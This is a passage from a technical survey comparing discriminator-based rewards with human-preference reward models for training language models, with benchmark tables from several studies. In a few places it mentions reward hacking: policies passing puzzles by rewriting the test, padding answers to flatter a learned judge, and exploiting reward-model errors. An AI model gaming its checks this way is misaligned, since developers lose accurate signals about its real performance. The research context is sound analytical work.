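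The discriminator beat the plain ratings by 12 points with Qwen and lost to them by 14 points with Gemma. A refitted discriminator stops rewarding higher ratings once the policy's ratings match the demonstrators', while the direct reward continues to reward them. This difference could explain the result if Gemma could write better answers than the demonstrations, by the judge's standard. SFT did not improve Gemma, which fits this explanation, but the explanation doesn't account for why the same direct reward harmed Qwen after SFT. It would help to know how often GPT-5.1's own answers beat those of each instruct model, since a perfect imitator could do no better than that.

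### Better answers without closer imitation

If PARED works by making the policy resemble the demonstrators, its responses should move closer to the demonstrations in the eight features. Qwen's responses did when training started from the instruct model, both in the experiment with two audiences and on UltraFeedback, where the squared distance from the demonstrations fell by 78%. Gemma's distance fell by only 10%, and its win rate from that starting point was 51.7%, so in these results closer imitation goes with higher quality.

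After SFT, the distance grew in the other two experiments, as it had in the one with two audiences, although the win rate rose each time.

| Experiment after SFT | Squared distance before PARED | Squared distance after PARED | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, two audiences | 0.0075 | 0.0236 | 79.0% | 85.8% |
| Gemma, two audiences | 0.0047 | 0.0079 | 50.1% | 61.8% |
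| Qwen, UltraFeedback | 0.0073 | 0.0112 | 56.1% | 66.6% |

Something other than closer imitation of these features must have improved the verdicts, so the theory of matching distributions doesn't account for PARED's best result. In the first experiment, the difference in length accounted for part of the growing distance, and judges like Gemini can favour longer answers. Wiliński and colleagues accept that style or length may explain some of the gain. Length is unlikely to explain all of it, because training against the frozen discriminator produced far longer answers and a much lower win rate.

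### Discriminators that read the whole response

GAD's discriminator takes the full text as input, and its training set is 50 times as large as PARED's. Chi and colleagues trained five student models on GPT-5-Chat's responses and compared GAD with SFT on the same data. GPT-4o wrote its own reference answer to each test prompt and scored the student's answer against it. The table gives scores on prompts from the same source as the training data, and average scores on three other test sets (Dolly, SelfInst and Vicuna).

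| Student | Familiar prompts: original | SFT | GAD | Other test sets: original | SFT | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |

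GAD scored higher than SFT in every row. On the other test sets, SFT barely improved the Qwen students and made the largest slightly worse, while GAD improved all of them. Chi and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning generalising better than SFT. They also found that the SFT student reproduced more of GPT-5-Chat's short word sequences than the GAD student did, yet scored lower. SFT apparently taught the student more about how GPT-5-Chat phrases its answers than about what makes them good.

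If GPT-4o gives higher scores to longer answers, this inflates GAD's lead over SFT, because SFT trained the students to write answers as short as GPT-5-Chat's. On Dolly, SFT cut the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student's average answer from 220 tokens to 152, close to the teacher's 149, while the GAD version averaged 225. Length can't explain GAD's lead over the original student, which scored 0.9 points lower on Dolly and 2.3 points lower on Vicuna with answers of nearly the same length.

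The largest student scored 52.1 on the familiar prompts, while its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7. A perfect imitator would tie with its teacher, so here too the judge's scores must reflect something besides resemblance.

Human raters also generally preferred GAD. They compared it with the original model and with SFT for three of the students. In almost all of these comparisons, GAD won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time.

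The gain depended heavily on the loss used to train the discriminator. When Chi and colleagues replaced the pairwise loss with ordinary cross-entropy, the smallest Qwen student scored 47.9 on familiar prompts and 46.4 on unfamiliar ones, barely above SFT. An ideal discriminator would produce the same ranking under either loss, so the difference must come from how well a real one learns from limited data.

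Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) combine human judgments with human-written demonstrations in *GLARE*, which trains a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to continue transcripts of real meetings. The model receives the discussion so far and a question the group has yet to settle, then writes the next stretch of conversation for all the speakers. A 3-billion-parameter discriminator receives the real continuation together with several written by the model, and learns to give the real one the highest score. This score is the model's reward, with a KL penalty, and the discriminator keeps learning from the model's new continuations.

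People judged the continuations in pairs. GLARE had an average win rate of 66% for making progress with the question, compared with 58% for SFT, and 70% for resembling a real meeting, compared with 55% for SFT. GLARE's gain over SFT was almost twice as large for realism as for progress, as one might expect from a reward for resembling people. The real continuations still did best on both measures. Huang and colleagues also tried DPO, but it didn't converge reliably on this task.

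### Correctness needs another signal

In principle, a discriminator could teach a model to be correct. Suppose every human bug fix works and half of the policy's fixes don't. The demonstrations then contain no broken fixes, so an ideal discriminator would give every broken fix a D of zero.

Damani and colleagues tested whether a real discriminator does this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to repair Python programs, then measured whether its repairs to 500 new programs passed all the tests and how many tokens each repair added or removed. People usually fix a bug with a small change, and the prompt asked the model not to rewrite the program from scratch.

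With the discriminator's score as the only reward, the model learned to make small edits but didn't fix more bugs. SFT had a similar result. Training on the tests alone raised accuracy, but the model didn't follow the instruction and rewrote whole programs. VARL, which uses both signals, raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as high as training on the tests alone. The sizes of its edits also closely matched those of human fixes.

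In one example, a program contained two mistakes. It stored the result of a Python sorting command that returns nothing, and it used the wrong symbol for powers. The SFT model corrected only the symbol. The model trained on the tests alone replaced the program with a different calculation, which was also wrong. VARL's model corrected both mistakes and left the rest almost unchanged.

Damani and colleagues infer that small edits are easy to recognise in the demonstrations, while correctness is only implicit. Their discriminator has to score a program immediately after reading it, without running it or reasoning about what it does.

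### How VARL combines the two signals

VARL's reward is v·D, where v is 1 when the tests pass and 0 when they don't. Damani and colleagues call this a gated reward. A broken fix earns 0, so a correct fix with a D of 0.2 earns more than any broken one. If the reward were v + D, a broken fix with a D of 0.9 would earn almost as much as a correct one with a D near zero.

The product also needs no coefficient to balance the two parts. Damani and colleagues say that it makes correctness the primary goal. That is true when comparing one correct response with one broken response, but not when comparing two methods. The average gated reward is the pass rate multiplied by the average D of the responses that pass. If rewriting a program succeeds 80% of the time with a D of 0.3, its average reward is 0.24. If a small edit succeeds 60% of the time with a D of 0.5, its average reward is 0.30, so training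 would favour the less reliable method. VARL's accuracy in bug fixing suggests that this conflict was mild for that task.

In a direct test, adding the verifier's and discriminator's scores gave similar results to multiplying them on bug fixing, where small edits suit both goals. Multiplying did much better on the puzzles that a model could pass by rewriting the test. When the scores are added, a model that cheats still gets the verifier's full point, even after the discriminator has learned to recognise the cheating.

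### A critic that reasons about the answer

RARO appears to contradict the finding about correctness, because it raised accuracy without a verifier. Cai and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models on three tasks: combining four numbers to make 24, answering general maths questions, and writing poems. Programs checked answers to the first two, but only for evaluation and to train a baseline with a verifier. GPT-5 judged how often the model's poem beat the expert's. The table gives results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the number puzzles and the 7-billion-parameter model on the other tasks.

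| Method | Number puzzles | Maths | Poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| DPO, best of three rounds | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Reward from the model's own probability of the expert answer | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Training with a verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

RARO nearly matched the verifier on the number puzzles, where checking a solution takes only a little arithmetic. In maths, where checking an answer can require solving the whole problem, it achieved about 60% of the verifier's improvement over the original model. SFT made the original model slightly worse at maths, probably because the demonstrations contained answers without reasoning.

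Unlike VARL's discriminator, RARO's critic writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and it is given the expert's answer and the policy's together, without labels showing which is which. On the maths questions with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, RARO scored 41.3% and SFT 35.7%. RARO scored 35.9% without the critic's reasoning, and 36.9% with a critic that reasoned but judged one answer at a time. The margin of error on each figure is about two points, so removing either feature eliminated most or all of the gain over SFT.

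The critic could be using the expert's answer partly as an answer key. If both answers give the same result, it can call a tie without checking whether that result is right, and the policy is rewarded for agreeing with the expert. But the critic also seems to judge correctness. When Cai and colleagues lowered the policy's reward for a tie from 0.6 to 0.2, accuracy on validation questions fell only from 42.0% to 40.8%. At 0.2, the policy would get more reward by disagreeing with the expert if the critic preferred the policy's answer more than one time in five when the two differed. That probably didn't happen, so the critic must usually have identified the expert's answer.

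The trained critic was also useful when no expert answer was available. Cai and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each maths question and had the critic choose one through a knockout tournament. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 53.6% with the smallest model and from 49.1% to 57.9% with the 3-billion-parameter one. Selection helped substantially here, but only modestly in PARED with the same number of samples. A critic that works through two solutions can find errors that wouldn't show up in a handful of ratings and topic proportions.

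### Stories and poems

The evidence is mixed on whether a discriminator is sufficient even for creative writing, which has no correct answer. Damani and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 25,000 popular stories from Reddit and then trained it with VARL. They replaced the tests with a language model that compared each story with a human one, and used a different judge, GPT-5.5, to evaluate the results.

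VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. A model that wrote as well as the human authors would score 50%. Training on the judge's verdict alone did slightly better, but about 30% of those stories were overwritten, compared with almost none from any other method. Training on the discriminator's score alone kept the stories close to human ones in style but hardly improved the win rate. SFT lowered the win rate because the stories lost coherence and fell into repetitive loops.

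Nearly all of the improvement in quality therefore came from the judge, while the discriminator preserved the variety and the human style. The result for bug fixing was similar, except that quality there meant passing the tests rather than being better than a human story.

RARO's poems don't fit this division. RARO was trained without a judge of quality, yet its poems beat the expert's poem 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% after SFT. The win rate rose with model size, from 7.8% at 1.5 billion parameters to 17.2% at 3 billion. The difference from VARL may arise because RARO's critic compared two complete poems directly, while VARL's discriminator received only a short description of one story. Another possible explanation is that RARO's policy planned its themes and form before writing, while VARL's wrote each story without any reasoning. Separating these explanations would require an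 experiment that changes one factor at a time.

### Judges, repeated runs and the price of demonstrations

Most of these results rely on a language model as the judge. People judged only GLARE's continuations and some of GAD's answers, and the bug fixes and maths were checked against tests or known solutions. The judges for PARED and for the stories were different models from the ones that supplied the training reward, which makes it less likely that the policies just learned to match the judge's preferences. But using a different model doesn't remove preferences that many language models share, such as for thorough, well-organised answers.

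The stated margins of error are also too narrow, because they leave out the variation between training runs that adversarial training is known to have. Wiliński and colleagues used a single random seed, and their intervals reflect only the limited number of test prompts. Cai and colleagues calculated theirs by resampling the test questions. For GAD, Chi and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 steps over about 2,400 steps and reported the one with the best GPT-4o score. Picking the best of dozens of checkpoints favours those that scored well by luck. Chi and colleagues chose the SFT checkpoint the same way, but GAD's lead of about half a point with the Llama students on familiar prompts is small enough to be luck.

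The trained models have between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters and date from 2024 and early 2025. In maths, RARO's lead over the other verifier-free methods grew with model size, from 3.6 points to 8.2, while GAD's lead over SFT stayed about the same across the three Qwen students. Neither trend is good evidence of how the methods would perform on models many times larger.

Developers can usually get more demonstrations when these come from another language model, as in PARED and GAD. With 500 demonstrations, adding PARED after SFT raised the win rate from 57.9% to 65.5%. SFT alone on 4,000 demonstrations raised it to 79.0%. When the demonstrator is a commercial model, paying for a few thousand more responses may be the better first step. The case for a discriminator is stronger when the demonstrations are people's bug fixes, stories or meetings, which are harder to produce on request.

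## How does a discriminator differ from a reward model trained on human preferences?

A developer who can't get enough demonstrations can instead ask people to compare responses and train a reward model on their choices. Both this reward model and a discriminator are classifiers, and a developer can use either model's score for best-of-n selection or as the reward in KL-regularised training. Both can also learn from pairs of responses with the Bradley–Terry loss, which pushes the score of one response above the other's.

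A reward model trained on human preferences learns to give a higher score to the response that a person judged better, whereas a discriminator learns to score the demonstration above the policy's response, even when the policy's response is better.

### What each label teaches

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) gives the usual model of preference labels, in which every response has a hidden reward r and people choose between two responses with probability

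P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

The ideal gap between a reward model's two scores is therefore the log-odds that people prefer one response to the other. If 70% of people prefer A to B in the running example, that gap is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The discriminator's gap is 2.77, because it comes from density ratios.

If the policy learns to answer A 80% of the time, as the demonstrators do, a refitted discriminator's gap falls to zero. The preference gap is still 0.85, since people's opinion of A and B doesn't depend on how often the policy gives each one.

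### A pair that the two scores rank differently

Consider an arithmetic question with three possible answers. The first is correct and has the usual layout, the second is wrong but has the usual layout, and the third is correct but has an unusual layout. Suppose that people choose a correct answer over a wrong one 90% of the time and don't care about layout. In the table, the wrong answer's preference score is set to zero.

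| Answer | Demonstrators | Reference policy | Discriminator's logit | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, usual layout | 90% | 50% | 0.59 | 2.20 |
| Wrong, usual layout | 9% | 30% | −1.20 | 0 |
| Correct, unusual layout | 1% | 20% | −3.00 | 2.20 |

If best-of-n has to choose between the last two answers, the discriminator picks the one with the mistake and the preference model picks the correct one. The discriminator is working correctly, because the unusual layout is stronger evidence than the mistake that the policy wrote the answer. The policy uses that layout 20 times as often as the demonstrators do, but makes the mistake only about three times as often.

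Training on the discriminator's logit with β = 1 reproduces the demonstrators' percentages, including their 9% error rate. Training on the preference score with the same β gives a policy that is wrong 4.5% of the time but uses the unusual layout 27% of the time. Which result is better depends on whether the developer cares about the layout.

The preference model's advantage also depends on people noticing the mistake. If they can't check the arithmetic and they choose the answer with the familiar layout 60% of the time, their labels will favour the wrong answer too.

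### Comparing two responses from one policy

Best-of-n and GRPO both compare responses that one policy wrote to the same prompt. Preference data can also have this form. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes preference tuning as showing a model pairs of its own answers and which one people preferred in each pair. A discriminator never trains on such comparisons, which helps explain PARED's modest gain from best-of-16.

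A preference reward model can also learn to recognise which model wrote a response if most of the preferred responses come from one model and most of the rejected ones from another. Preference data avoid this problem when people compare responses by the same policy, which a developer has to arrange.

### Data and cost

A discriminator needs demonstrations, but generating its negatives takes only computation. Each preference label needs a judgment about a particular pair of answers. People can usually choose between two answers faster than they can write a good one, so human demonstrations may well cost more per example. The comparison changes when the demonstrations already exist. For example, *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) used the abstracts of grant proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded.

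The amount of training data varies too much to give a simple rule. PARED used 4,000 demonstrations and GAD used 200,000. For preference reward models, *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training sets of 80,000 pairs, 2.4 million and about 15 million. The 2.4 million include judgments by AI systems and the 15 million came from public forums, so not all of these labels came from paid raters.

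### Matching the demonstrations or going beyond them

With a refitted discriminator, the policy can't gain anything by improving on the demonstrations, because an answer better than the demonstrator's still gets the label 0. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that for a substantial share of prompts, the demonstration is no better than the model's response, or is partly worse. A reward fitted to such pairs can pick up accidental differences.

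Preference labels have no such ceiling, provided that people can recognise an answer better than any they were given as an example. In the arithmetic example, lowering β to 0.1 with the preference score practically eliminates wrong answers, while an ideal refitted discriminator would keep the policy close to the demonstrators' 9%. (A frozen discriminator with β = 0.5 would cut the errors to 1.6%, but only because the policy started out making more of them than the demonstrators.)

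The same slope can also push a policy too far towards the majority answer. In the running example, a preference model with β = 0.1 leads to a policy that answers A 99.9% of the time, even though 30% of people prefer B. With a refitted discriminator, the policy would still answer B about a fifth of the time. The slope also persists where the preference model is wrong, so training continues to exploit its errors, which produced the falling curves that Gao and colleagues measured.

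A discriminator accuracy near 50% doesn't prove that the policy has succeeded. Fanconi and colleagues treat it as a good sign only if the policy's accuracy on held-out questions also rises. When the reward rises or the discriminator's accuracy falls without that improvement, they call it reward–task decoupling. They saw this more often when the discriminator scored individual tokens, probably because its mistakes could then affect the reward in more places. A preference reward model also needs to be checked against a measure of performance other than the reward itself.

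### Scale and staleness

A reward model's preference score has no fixed limits, and neither does the score of a pairwise discriminator such as GAD's. Whether the reward is bounded therefore depends on which output is used as the reward, not on the training labels. Bou and colleagues use the probability D, which lies between 0 and 1, because they found it stable in practice.

The labels affect how far apart the scores move. When 90% of people prefer the same response in a pair, a gap of 2.2 minimises the reward model's loss. But if every policy output differs recognisably from every demonstration, no finite gap minimises the discriminator's loss, so the scores keep moving apart until training stops.

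Both scorers also become less reliable as the policy changes, for different reasons. A frozen discriminator has the wrong target once the policy changes. A preference model's target stays the same, but the policy may start writing responses unlike any that people judged, and the model's scores for those are extrapolations. Refitting a discriminator takes new samples and computation. Updating a preference model also takes new judgments, so developers who update one usually do it in rounds. Li and colleagues describe iterative versions of DPO that repeatedly collect new labels on the model's latest responses, typically from another language model rather than people. That's cheaper, but the policy then learns the other model's preferences.

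| | Discriminator | Preference reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Label | which response is the demonstration | which response people judged better |
| Ideal gap between two scores | difference in log density ratios | log-odds of people's choice |
| Data | demonstrations and policy outputs | judged pairs of responses |
| Target when refreshed | match the demonstrations | raise the predicted preference |
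| Reward once the policy matches the demonstrations | flat | still favours preferred responses |
| Cost of refreshing | samples and computation | samples, computation and new judgments |
| Typical failure | rewards the writer's habits | rewards whatever impresses the judge |

*What Broke & Why* describes the failure in the last column when it says a learned judge can be "flattered, padded, and fooled". PARED's frozen discriminator also led to padding. Refitting the discriminator largely fixed this, but refitting a preference model won't help if the people who label its data prefer long answers.

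### When the two kinds of label agree

On some tasks, it hardly matters where the labels come from. Suppose a question has only one correct answer and the demonstrators always give it. If the policy is right 40% of the time, an ideal discriminator gives the correct answer a D of 1/(1 + 0.4), about 0.71, and every wrong answer zero. If the policy is right 95% of the time, the correct answer still gets about 0.51. The policy matches the demonstrators only when it is never wrong, and until then the reward is still higher for the correct answer than for wrong ones.

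Bou and colleagues tested this with Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), which trains a policy on the score of a judge, a separate language model that they keep updating. The judge receives the final answer without the policy's reasoning and outputs a single token, from which they read D. RAL's training used no correctness checks. On multiplication of four-digit numbers, training with judges of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters led to about the same accuracy as training on an exact check. On Countdown-Code, the puzzles that Damani and colleagues used, training with a 32-billion-parameter judge eventually did better than training on the exact check, after 4,000 steps. SFT reached about 45% on these puzzles.

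These results are much better than those for bug fixing with a discriminator alone, and the tasks help explain why. A product or a short formula leaves little room for style, whereas a program offers easy clues such as the size of the edit. Bou and colleagues also suggest that long training works as a curriculum, because once the policy has matched the superficial features, the judge can use only deeper differences. Larger judges and longer runs did help, which fits this explanation. But the comparison with the exact check isn't quite even, because Bou and colleagues trained RAL for longer than the baselines.

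The policy wrote each grant abstract from the proposal's title alone, with no correct answer to match. Scientists found its abstracts harder to tell from real ones than those of leading commercial models, which is strong evidence that they resemble real abstracts. This doesn't show whether the proposed research was any good. Testing that would require asking reviewers which project they would rather fund.

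### POLAR: learn to tell policies apart, then learn what people prefer

Dou and colleagues combine the two kinds of label in a reward model called POLAR (Policy Discriminative Learning). It takes a prompt, a reference response and a candidate response, and scores how well the candidate matches the reference.

In pre-training, one language model writes two continuations of the same text, a₁ and a₂, and a different model writes b. The loss is

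−log σ(r(x, a₁, a₂) − r(x, a₁, b))

Here a₁ is the reference, and the loss falls as a₂'s score rises relative to b's. POLAR learns to judge whether two texts came from the same model, for any pair of models, whereas an ordinary discriminator learns to recognise one demonstrator. POLAR's training texts came from 184 models and checkpoints and required no human labels. The 7-billion-parameter version used 3.6 trillion tokens of them.

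Pre-training can't teach POLAR which differences matter to people. For that, Dou and colleagues used 150,000 prompts with three responses each, which people ranked from best to worst. The best response serves as the reference, and the second-best has to score higher than the third:

−log σ(r(x, best, second) − r(x, best, third))

They then tested whether POLAR could predict human rankings. It received the top-ranked response as its reference and had to choose between the next two. The table gives average accuracy for the 1.8-billion-parameter version and some alternatives.

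| Scorer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| POLAR, pre-training only | 66.3% |
| POLAR, with human rankings | 74.0% |
| Similarity to the reference, from a text-embedding model | 65.5% |
| Skywork 27B preference model, without the reference | 72.4% |

Without the human rankings, pre-training did little better than a simple measure of similarity, which is good evidence that recognising the writer isn't the same as judging quality. The larger POLAR model's headline gains, such as a rise from 54.8% to 81.0% on science and technology questions, come from categories where the older preference models were weak. On average, the smaller POLAR model beat the Skywork model by only 1.6 points.

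The gains were clearer when Dou and colleagues used the scores to train policies. With the 7-billion-parameter POLAR as the reward, Llama-3.1-8B's average over 20 benchmarks rose from 47.4 to 56.3. The best conventional preference model, with 72 billion parameters, raised it to 49.6. Qwen2.5-32B's average rose from 64.5 to 70.5 with POLAR and to 67.2 with the same conventional model.

POLAR had an advantage in these runs because it compared every response with a reference written by a strong model such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1. A set of runs with InternLM3-8B shows how much each component contributed.

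| Training of InternLM3-8B | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| SFT on the reference responses | 56.4 |
| Preference model, same human rankings | 59.7 |
| The same, with a reference response as input | 60.8 |
| The same, with POLAR's pre-training | 63.2 |

The pre-training added 2.4 points, and the reference added about one point. All three reward models used human rankings, so the experiment doesn't show how much POLAR could improve a policy without them.

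Dou and colleagues say POLAR needs far fewer labels than other reward models, 150,000 compared with tens of millions. But they give conflicting figures for Skywork's labelled data, about 40 million samples in one place and 80,000 pairs in another. If the smaller figure is right, POLAR used more labels than Skywork. Pre-training POLAR also took a lot of compute, using 912 GPUs for 175 hours.

One of their examples resembles the arithmetic question above. The question is how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the reference is a single sentence with the answer 3. A near-copy of the reference with the answer 2 scored −9.5, while a correct answer that first went through the letters scored −6.5. POLAR therefore ranked the correct answer in a different style above the typical but wrong one. Style still mattered a lot, though, since a correct answer worded more like the reference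 scored −1.3.

### A discriminator inside the policy

It's also possible to train on either kind of label without a separate scorer. Rearranging the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the reward, apart from a constant for each prompt:

r̂(x,y) = β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

This is called an implicit reward, because the policy's own probabilities determine it. DPO inserts r̂ into the Bradley–Terry loss:

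−log σ(r̂(x,y⁺) − r̂(x,y⁻))

With human preferences, y⁺ is the response people chose. If y⁺ is instead a demonstration and y⁻ is a policy output, the loss is the same as GAD's discriminator loss, except that the policy supplies the scores. Wiliński and colleagues point out that DPO and PARED can therefore learn from the same pairs.

Self-play fine-tuning (Chen and colleagues) repeats this in rounds. In each round, the previous version of the model generates the negatives and serves as π_ref. Li and colleagues show that this is a form of adversarial imitation in which the same network serves as both the policy and the reward.

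The running example shows how the labels change the outcome. Suppose that β is 2 and that training fully minimises the loss in every round. The table compares self-play on demonstrations with repeated DPO on people's choices, 70% of which favour A.

| Round | Chance of A, demonstrations | Chance of A, preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
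| 20 | 0.80 | 0.999 |

Self-play settles at the demonstrators' 80%, while the preference version never settles, because each round starts from the last one and people still prefer A. With β = 0.5, self-play would jump between 20% and 98.5% forever. (These numbers follow from the formulas, and real training stops well short of the minimum in each round.)

The implicit reward, r̂, is a log-ratio of probabilities, so it has no upper or lower limit. Li and colleagues replace the Bradley–Terry loss with a squared error that pulls r̂ towards a fixed positive value on demonstrations and the corresponding negative value on the previous model's outputs. Since r̂ measures how far the policy has moved, the squared error also discourages large changes in a response's probability within one round. In their runs, the gradient's size stayed between about 10 and 100, whereas with the original loss it started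 near 10,000 and fell to about 0.0001.

Li and colleagues tested both versions on four multiple-choice benchmarks, averaging over five random seeds. With Qwen3-4B, the mean score across benchmarks was 64.9 after SFT, 64.8 after three rounds of the original self-play and 66.7 after three rounds of the bounded version. With Qwen3-14B, the means were 73.3, 73.4 and 74.0. The bounded version improved the scores, while the original scored about the same as SFT. However, multiple-choice tests are a poor measure of how well a model imitates the demonstrators' writing. The convergence proof applies to the average of the policies from all rounds, but a developer would use the last policy.

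Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* that even SFT has an implicit reward. They start from the goal of matching the demonstrators under a KL penalty, measure the mismatch by total variation distance, and substitute the formula for r̂. The terms that depend on the policy then reduce to the usual SFT objective. Their simplification for total variation needs more care, because it holds only for a bounded reward and a log-ratio is unbounded. Even without the proof, the log-ratio is useful in practice, since Sun and van der Schaar found that selecting responses by the log-ratio between a fine-tuned model and its starting point worked about as well as selecting them with a trained discriminator.

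An implicit discriminator saves memory and avoids a reinforcement-learning loop. But a developer can't restrict its input with a feature map or read its coefficients, as they can with PARED. It also has to be the same size as the policy, whereas Bou and colleagues improved RAL's results by enlarging its judge without changing the policy.

### When preference data are still needed

The case for a discriminator is strongest when good examples exist but judgments are hard to get. Few people can say which of two grant abstracts describes the better experiment, but funded proposals are public. Dou and colleagues add that raters apply different standards, so preference labels are often inconsistent. A discriminator's labels always record correctly where a response came from, and they reflect properties that nobody thought to ask raters about, such as variety or the size of an edit.

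A developer needs preference data, or some other signal of quality, when the policy already writes as well as the available demonstrators, when the demonstrations contain faults the developer doesn't want to copy, or when two responses are equally typical but one is better. Even studies of discriminators mostly depend on preferences for evaluation, because a discriminator's own score can't show that a policy has improved.

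Many developers have both demonstrations and human preference data, and *AAPA* (Qian, An et al., 2025) treats the two as complementary. It adds a fixed discriminator, adapted from POLAR, to ordinary GRPO training. The discriminator compares each response, sentence by sentence, with a stored answer from a much larger Qwen model. Its score trains the policy towards that answer, while the main reward encourages improvement. The training prompts set requirements that a program can check, so the paper tests combining demonstrations with a quality signal in general, not with human preferences specifically.

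On two instruction-following benchmarks, Qwen3-0.6B scored 74.1 with GRPO alone, 77.4 with SFT before GRPO, and 79.9 with the best combination, which also used a discriminator. Most of the gain therefore came from adding SFT. Qwen3-4B outscored the 235-billion-parameter model that wrote its demonstrations, but the discriminator contributed little to that result, adding only 0.9 points to the score from SFT followed by GRPO.
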